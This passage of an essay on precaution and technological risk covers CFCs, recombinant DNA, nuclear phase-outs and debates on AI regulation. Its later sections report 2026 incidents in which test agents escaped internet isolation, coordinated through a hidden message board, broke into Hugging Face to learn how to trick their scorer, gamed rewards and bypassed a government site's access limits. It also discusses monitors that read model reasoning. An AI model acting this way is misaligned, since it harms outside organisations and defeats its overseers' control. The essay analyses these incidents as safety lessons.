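- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

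A chlorine atom is not used up when it destroys an ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands of them. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, only four years after the warning. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2% to 4%. Someone assessing the ban that year could reasonably have concluded that it was a response to a false alarm.

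In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. The models had left out reactions that turn chlorine into a more destructive form on the surfaces of icy clouds. As with Castle Bravo, the model error had made the danger look smaller than it was.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. The treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

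The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the warning about CFCs, about half the time the first climate treaty took, and it actually reduced the harm. CFCs were much easier to give up than fossil fuels. A few companies made most of them, with DuPont alone making about a quarter, and substitutes were within reach. DuPont opposed controls for years but supported international limits from 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

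Free riding was also less of a problem. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. Even if the country had made the cuts alone, it would have gained about $1,363 billion, or 65 times the cost. These sums depend heavily on assumptions about the distant future, but the gain would have exceeded the cost even if the estimate were many times too high. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for substitutes.

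*Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) names human-made chemicals as the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and cites signs of recovery since countries reduced them. Recovery is slow because CFCs remain in the air for decades. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports a more recent estimate of the 2070s for the Antarctic hole.

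The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. Scientists attribute its size to unusually strong polar winds, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. Even this early action came too late for some people, since the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years.

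### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

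In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from tumour viruses. The moratorium was voluntary, but researchers appear to have kept to it.

About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

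The rules were strict at first, but the Institutes began relaxing them within three years. Researchers had fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice had not become infected. Ordinary recombinant experiments had caused no known illness. By the early 1980s most of the work needed only basic precautions, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

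The fear was therefore largely a false alarm, at least for ordinary experiments. It does not appear among the 88 cases that Hansen and colleagues collected, which suggests that their search missed other false alarms too. But the precautions held research back little. The full pause lasted about seven months, and the rules that followed were easy to loosen as evidence came in. The scientists could have learned much less if they had stopped the research permanently.

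The Asilomar meeting worked under favourable conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, one funder had power over many of them, and no company yet had a product to protect. The organisers also left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. The meeting is good evidence that scientists can agree on precautions against accidents, but it offers little guidance on deliberate misuse.

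### The deaths from closing nuclear plants

Caution about nuclear power has done far more harm. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors within months, and it closed the last three in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaye Jha estimated the effects of the first closures. They trained a statistical model on hourly records from power stations to predict how each plant would have run had the reactors stayed open, then compared the predictions with what happened.

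Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. A 2019 working paper estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and put the total cost at $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from these deaths. The version published in 2022 gives a lower cost, between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, but deaths from pollution are still the largest part.

To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the phase-out would have had to avert accidents that would have killed an average of 1,100 people a year. In 2005, the World Health Organization estimated that Chernobyl would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. At that toll, the phase-out would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Chernobyl about every four years. Some critics of nuclear power estimate 30,000 to 60,000 deaths across Europe, which would mean one every 27 to 55 years. Even that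 rate is implausibly high for German reactors, which had the strong containment buildings that Chernobyl lacked.

The comparison leaves out evacuations and contaminated land. The number of deaths is also an estimate from models, because individual deaths can't be traced to a particular coal plant. If the phase-out led Germany to build wind and solar power faster, the actual number would be lower. But these omissions and uncertainties would have to be very large to reverse the result.

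*The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, a 2024 conversation between magazine editor Clara Collier and Crawford, discusses the same mistake in the United States, the overregulation of nuclear power. Collier calls it a terrible policy mistake and traces it partly to reasonable fears of nuclear weapons and of fallout from tests such as Bravo. She says people who draw attention to a real risk cannot easily control how strongly others respond.

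Hansen and Tickner do not count nuclear power as a false alarm, because the United States never formally banned new plants and there were other reasons to stop building them. Utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, more than three years before Three Mile Island, largely because of high borrowing costs and slower growth in demand for electricity. This is a good reason not to blame the halt entirely on public fear. But Hansen and Tickner fault others for considering only part of the risk, then do the same themselves when they weigh accidents, waste and cost without counting deaths from the coal that utilities burned instead.

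### Safety as a product of progress

Jason Crawford, the other speaker in that conversation, founded The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological progress. He sees reducing risk as part of progress and thinks people underrate how much technical work it takes. His example is Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body that insurers supported. From the 1890s its engineers devised tests and standards for electrical parts, building materials and firefighting equipment. Crawford's claim that only this work made it possible to reduce fires dramatically is probably too strong, since cities also improved their building laws and fire brigades.

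Much of the history fits Crawford's view. Safer strike-anywhere matches and safer boilers depended on research, and the replacement for CFCs was a new chemical. Stopping all research in these fields would have prolonged the old hazards. Crawford accepts that AI developers should test their models before release, but he opposes a new agency with power to approve them because he expects it to block useful technology.

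Safety has often improved after deaths that people could have prevented with what they already knew. In 1937 an American company sold the antibiotic sulfanilamide as a liquid, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had checked the mixture's flavour but not its toxicity, which a simple animal test would have revealed. The law did not require such a test. The next year, Congress required companies to show regulators that a new drug was safe before selling it.

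## When to wait and when to learn from use

Many harms are harder to find in advance than the poison in the 1937 medicine, because they appear only once a technology is in wide use. The British researcher David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, control has become "costly and slow".

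In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) explains this dilemma with Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the effects are plain, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too.

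### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and fixing it is fast and inexpensive.

*Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, describes practical advice from Collingridge that later writers mostly overlook. He recommended keeping several options open, choosing projects with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. He distrusted technologies, such as nuclear power and the space shuttle, that had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. But small units give up economies of scale.

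He also saw that acting on a mistake can hide it. Energy planners who expected demand to grow built large power stations as a precaution. Customers then used the plentiful electricity, which seemed to confirm the forecast. Experts can hide a mistake too. In the 1930s one scientist, Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

Asbestos would have failed Collingridge's test because the cancers took decades to appear. CFCs also failed it, because companies could stop making them but nobody could remove them from the air. Replacing the white phosphorus in matches was much easier, yet Britain took 65 years to ban it. Even an easy correction needs somebody with the power and the will to make it. Genus and Stirling make the related criticism that Collingridge never explained how the people a technology affects would gain a say.

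Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some idea of what might go wrong. In 1908, for example, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring exhaust fumes. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial, and a less flexible approach may be better when the need is urgent, as it was in the search for an AIDS cure. Croy therefore suggests only that some of the options under development should be easy to correct.

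He is right that the exact amount is hard to set, but people can often compare two designs without predicting a particular accident. For example, a plant that stores less toxic gas will have smaller leaks, whatever causes them.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule for how governments should act while the evidence is incomplete, and it has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. They can still decide that a measure costs too much.

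A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists wrote a stronger version at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong form, unlike the weak one, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

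The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the strong form, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option. A government that closes nuclear plants to prevent accidents may end up with more deaths from coal smoke, as Germany did.

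Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, and they tend to assume nature is harmless. They also worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than about less vivid ones, such as heat waves. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), he proposes weighing costs against benefits instead.

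Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that American law already applies the strong form to new medicines without causing paralysis. He applies the principle only to serious threats, and treats it as a presumption that a company can overcome, for example by showing that a product's benefits exceed its costs.

His main argument is that the burden of proof determines who does the research. The 1976 US chemicals law, as it stood when he wrote, required the government to prove that a chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" before restricting it. Companies had little reason to look for harm, and basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in ordinary products.

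Sachs answers the charge of paralysis well. A rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes something new does give guidance, which is to leave things as they are until the proposer has made the case. But this is good guidance only if the status quo is reasonably safe. Testing new reactors strictly but existing coal plants not at all would protect the more dangerous technology, so Sunstein's point about overlooked risks still stands.

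### Permission by default

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defends the opposite starting point in his book *Permissionless Innovation*. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies unless somebody can make a strong case that serious harm will follow. In his view, society can deal with most problems as they arise, for instance by making companies pay for the damage they cause. He argues that designing policy around the worst case also prevents the best case. He often cites the internet, which American governments let companies develop in the 1990s without first getting permission. An advantage of this approach is that people find out what a technology does by using it.

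Thierer's post *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism* (2018) argues that governments struggle to keep up with technology because people quickly adopt new tools and expect better ones, while governments have become less able to adapt. Rules that officials write in advance may therefore be out of date when they take effect. But the same lag also weakens the case for permission by default, since a government that cannot keep up will be slow to correct any harm that use reveals.

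To learn from accidents, people also need to know what caused them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare transport with social media in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. When a vehicle fails, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so companies have felt less pressure to change. Even carmakers did not accept responsibility for safety in their industry's early decades. Requiring companies to compensate victims may not be enough to make them improve safety, as the boiler laws showed.

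### What a year of waiting is worth

An invented example shows when each approach is better. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being harmless. It brings a benefit of 100 over ten years if it is harmless and a loss of 500 if it is harmful. Waiting a year gives up a benefit of 10 if the technology is harmless and nothing if it is harmful.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average value |
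|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait for a test that settles the matter | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| Deploy now and stop any harm early | 100 | −50 | 85 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 90 | −500 | 31 |

Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40 on average. Waiting a year for a conclusive test is worth about twice as much. But if people can stop the harm early, limiting it to 50, deploying now is worth 85, slightly more than waiting. If people would learn nothing during the year, waiting is worse than deploying now because it only delays both the benefit and the harm.

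Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it will reveal the harm and if the loss it prevents outweighs the benefit it delays. Let p be the chance of harm, H the loss from deploying a harmful technology, after any correction, and D the benefit lost by waiting. With a conclusive test, waiting is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × D

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The left-hand side is 50 if nobody can stop the harm and 5 if people can stop it early.

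The case for deploying now is fragile because it holds only if the loss from harm, after correction, is less than 90. If the loss is the full 500 whenever early correction fails, correction has to work at least 91% of the time.

The case for waiting is more robust, because the test need not be conclusive. Suppose the test never flags a harmless technology but detects only a fifth of harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 81 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 41, still slightly more than deploying now with no way to stop the harm.

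More testing before release may not help if the tests are flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made. Another year of the same tests would not have helped. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the general point that many effects become clear only as people deploy a technology and expand its use.

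A small trial can help in such cases. Suppose a tenth of the intended users try the technology for a year, and both benefit and harm are proportional to the number of users and the length of use. A harmless technology would then be worth 91, and a harmful one would be worth −5 because of the harm done during the trial. The average is 81.4, about the same as waiting for a conclusive test. But this works only if the harm shows up within the year and is limited to the people in the trial.

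### When nobody knows the chances

A rough estimate of the chance of harm is sometimes enough to decide whether to wait. With a loss of 500, waiting for a conclusive test is better whenever that chance exceeds about 2%. With a loss of 50, it has to exceed about 17%. Experts whose estimates range from 5% to 15% would agree to wait when the loss is 500 and not to wait when it is 50. If their estimates ranged from 1% to 10%, they would disagree about the larger loss.

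Real estimates can differ far more than this. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart, NASA's managers said they had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price (2023) uses the case in *Big Bang, Low Bar* to argue that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The rule above implies the same. If the loss were a million instead of 500, waiting would be better even at a chance of about one in 100,000.

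Price notes that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. He concludes that people need much stronger evidence to dismiss the risk of an AI catastrophe than to ask others to take it seriously.

This is a good reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe, but a weaker reason to ban the technology. A ban might also have a small chance of leading to disaster, for example by preventing a defence against some other danger. Since either choice could lead to enormous losses, the decision would depend on two tiny probabilities that nobody knows, and a model error could make the estimate of either one far too low.

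Some harms would leave no chance to learn from them. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that continued progress may eventually produce a technology that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing and cooperation. He asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

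In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and a surface covered in magnesium sand. Ordinary fires cannot burn there, so its inhabitants have never seen fire. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the first scientist to start a magnesium fire might burn the whole planet. Trial and error cannot protect people from a mistake like that. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the real world is vulnerable in this way, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not.

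### The dispute over AI

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly, so governments face Collingridge's dilemma with less time to resolve it. They may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

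*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adds that developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. Terence Tao, a mathematician, had expected the problems in one mathematics test to stay too hard for AI for several years. OpenAI's o3 model then solved over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved 2%. Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for strong action can weaken as evidence accumulates. For example, closing borders does the most good before an epidemic has spread, when officials know least about it.

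They want rules that change as evidence arrives. The main AI rules they examine allow amendments but do not specify what evidence should lead to one. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lists high-risk uses, but it is unclear what information would justify adding or removing one. Collingridge's advice therefore applies to regulation too, as the early rules on genetic engineering showed.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against demanding too much evidence before acting. A high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to study, even though it sounds neutral. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used similar demands to delay regulation. The paper proposes that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, for instance by requiring developers to register models, allow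 independent risk assessments and report incidents.

The argument is persuasive for rules like these, which impose little burden and are useful even if the danger turns out to be small. It gives less support to burdensome restrictions. Because tobacco was deadly, tobacco companies were wrong to demand more proof. The same demand would have been reasonable about saccharin, which turned out not to be deadly.

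Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. They doubt that anyone can put a useful probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate risk from past car crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but people forecasting an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model.

Narayanan and Kapoor call some risks "speculative", meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. In their view, this category includes catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. They would study this risk before imposing drastic restrictions.

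They also expect to have time, because AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, and organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Electricity took nearly forty years to raise measured productivity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Many of their proposals would help whatever AI turns out to be like. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and controls on dangerous materials hinder bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. Like Casper and his co-authors, they also want incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more transparency from developers. Both groups would make companies disclose more now, but they differ mainly on what governments should do before the evidence is available.

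Narayanan and Kapoor's more controversial proposals are to encourage competition and the open release of models. They think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would create single points of failure, because many products would share the same weaknesses and one theft could defeat the whole policy. They admit that wide release could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

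However, once people have downloaded an openly released model, its developer cannot recall the copies. The decision to release it is therefore hard to reverse and fails Collingridge's test, even if it is right. The argument from slow adoption also covers only harms that grow with the number of users. It does not cover a system that could do great damage during testing or with only one user.

### Could partial safety make things worse?

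In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safety measures may be dangerous. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so with it she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
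2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues find this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle, but they think it is hard to answer. The argument does not apply to most ordinary precautions. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not make it more powerful.

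The first premise is the obvious one to reject. A safety measure that can prevent failure altogether may be worth having even if any remaining failure is worse. Suppose failure is certain without the measure and would be 50% worse with it. The measure would still reduce the expected loss if it prevented failure more than a third of the time.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, while the possible damage may keep growing. If a later failure would be 100 times as bad, the measure would have to prevent more than 99% of failures. The argument is therefore much stronger if the harm AI can do has no practical limit.

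It also assumes that an early failure would make the later one less likely or less severe. Cappelen and colleagues raise the case of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. Leaving the village unprotected makes the first attack smaller but saves nobody in the town. They reply that the first attack might lead the town to improve its defences. Bhopal is a reason not to count on this, because the plant's managers did not treat its earlier accidents as warnings.

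They concede that handles fixed to the rock might make the climber safer even though she climbed higher, because she would be less likely to fall and could grab a handle on the way down if she did. Limiting how much damage a system can do, as Kletz recommended for chemical plants, is more like adding handles than giving her chalk.

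## How far AI development resembles these cases

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Agents are AI models that act on their own, such as by writing and running programs, until they finish a task. The companies reported exposed data and passwords but no injuries, so the accidents were far smaller than Castle Bravo or Bhopal. The 2026 accidents are still useful evidence of whether AI developers fail in the same ways as the bomb designers, plant managers and factory owners did.

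### Surprises and the first reactor

AI models have repeatedly done more than experts expected, much as Bravo released more energy than its designers expected. Terence Tao's mistaken forecast about a mathematics test is one example. *Pacing the Frontier*, a set of employees' comments saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes two Google researchers' accounts of similar surprises. Matthew Rahtz, who has worked for three years on measuring what AI can do, called the recent pace a shock. Stephanie Chan wrote that progress has surprised her every few months, however often she updates her predictions.

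Chan seems to consistently expect too little, since random errors would sometimes lead her to expect too much. But both comments come from people who signed a petition about the speed of AI, and they are more likely than others to remember such surprises.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, compare the Castle Bravo test with an experiment that went as predicted, the first nuclear reactor. They describe it in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Enrico Fermi started the reactor in December 1942 under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. It was a stack of uranium and 45,000 graphite blocks with no containment building, and the labourers who stacked it were school dropouts waiting for the draft.

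In a reactor, each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each split causes k new splits on average, one split leads to kⁿ splits in the nth round. Over a thousand rounds, the reaction shrinks to almost nothing if k is 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold if k is 1.01.

Fermi raised k to about 1.0006. He said beforehand which movement of the control rod would start the climb. Radioactivity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000 times, as he expected. He knew that at a k of about 1.0065 the reaction would grow too fast for anyone to control, so he stopped well short of that level.

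Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding kept Chicago safe, and that inspectors and rule books could not have replaced it. They write that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. They admit that Fermi might have missed something, and cite Bravo as an example of how that happens.

Bravo complicates this contrast, because its designers also had good physics and still left out a reaction. Even a theory as good as theirs would not let AI developers rule out a surprise, which makes the developers' position look worse. But engineers ran high-pressure boilers for decades without knowing why they burst, and although many people died, the survivors eventually learned to build safer ones. Working without a theory is far more dangerous if nobody would survive the first large failure. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that nobody would survive such a failure of advanced AI, but Fermi's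 reactor doesn't show that they are right.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI announced that its agents had carried out the attack.

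OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had been testing how well several models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face looking for help with the test, ran programs on dozens of its servers, and obtained some private data. Most of the activity came from a model OpenAI never meant to release.

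METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, studied about 1,300 records of the agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board between 7 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within four hours of the first message, the agents had a way to cheat on every task. But they believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, and the attack did not improve their scores.

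The test encouraged this behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked.

As at Bhopal, most of the safeguards existed but were not in use:

| Safeguard | During the tests | What OpenAI found afterwards |
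|---|---|---|
| Instructions and controls used in ChatGPT | not applied | can make such attacks over 100 times rarer |
| Automatic review of agents' actions | not applied | would have flagged many dangerous actions |
| Monitors that read a model's written reasoning | not running on these tests | would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in |
| Isolation from the internet | in place and tested | agents got around it |

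Union Carbide's managers apparently switched off the refrigeration to save money. OpenAI had a better reason for removing some of its controls, which was to learn what the models could do without them. But a monitor that only reads a model's reasoning does not change what the model can do, so this reason does not explain why the monitors were off. Running them takes computing power, and OpenAI has since promised to spend much more on it. The decision to treat internal tests differently from products was a common cause, since it left out three safeguards at once.

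OpenAI's figures may overstate how well its safeguards work. The claim about the monitors applies to the version in use after the incident, and the company had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the investigation. METR and Redwood could not check the claim because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

The isolation failed for a reason more like the one that undid Bravo's fallout forecast. OpenAI had tested the barrier but assumed the agents would work alone. Instead, they divided up the work and shared what they learned, which made them far more capable together than any one of them. A larger safety margin based on what a single agent could do might not have corrected for that assumption.

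OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal system, and the security team repaired the system and fixed some weaknesses. The leaders handling that problem did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs.

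OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, seven to eight weeks after its team's observation. That lag was much shorter than the 54 years for phossy jaw in Britain, but it was still far too long, because the agents went from finding exposed Hugging Face passwords to controlling parts of Hugging Face's systems in about two days. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

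### Three developers and one contractor

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. The company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into real systems in six of those runs, affecting three organisations. The earliest of the six dated from April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, meant that they did have access. The three models involved behaved differently:

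- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as a fictional one in the test, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
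- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then realised that the target was real and stopped.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, and at that rate a million runs would produce about 43 break-ins. The rate must have been much higher among the tests that had internet access by mistake, since properly isolated tests could not have led to break-ins.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is fair for most of the activity, because the models had instructions to attack and a false description of their surroundings. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the description was false. Anthropic finds it hopeful that the newest model decided to stop, but warns that three cases are not a controlled comparison.

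Models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all got online and compromised outside organisations during tests with the contractor Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Irregular said that no model had made a sophisticated escape and that it had no unresolved problems. CTV News reports that Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular for giving its model internet access. Meta learned of the break-in only when Irregular told it, according to Infosecurity's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*.

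Developers who hire the same outside tester are all exposed to its mistakes, even though the tester is supposed to give each of them a second opinion. The companies all describe a misconfiguration, though not necessarily the same one. Anthropic accepts that it could have checked the connections and watched the tests as they ran. If all three developers had done so, a mistake at Irregular would have been much less likely to affect them all.

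### Known problems and late notice

Match makers tolerated phossy jaw for decades after doctors had described it. The nearest equivalent in AI is reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by a method its developers did not intend. Researchers have known about it for at least ten years. OpenAI's review found that a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder.

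This history resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA more than the behaviour of the match makers Bryant and May. Unlike them, OpenAI was trying to fix the problem. Most reward hacks are harmless shortcuts, such as copying an answer from a public website, so years of minor cheating gave people little reason to expect a break-in.

An incident in Australia is closer to the Victorian cases, because the company knew of it for a month before telling the organisation affected. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an agent questions about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. A government website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some of the information. The agent got around the restriction, read files that were not public and wrote files to an internal server. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives most of the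 dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the system | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the break-in | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia, which runs the site | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber-security agency | 89 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 98 |

OpenAI said it spent the 30 days between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Anthropic had taken three days after identifying its own incidents to notify the organisations it could reach, so a month was not always necessary, though OpenAI was reviewing misbehaviour more widely. OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox for reporting security weaknesses. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called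 both the delay and the method unacceptable.

The government was also slow. Its systems did not detect the break-in, and it took two weeks to tell the public after receiving OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later reported delays in Canberra, based on emails and texts.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The files included combined statistics and internal file names. Investigators were still checking whether agents had affected three other public bodies. But Services Australia was a bystander, like the families living beside the Bhopal plant. It had not asked for the test and could not protect itself by refusing to use OpenAI's products.

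OpenAI itself reported the incident, whereas Bryant and May admitted its hidden cases only when inspectors confronted it. A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether Australian law is suited to AI agents.

### The employees' letter

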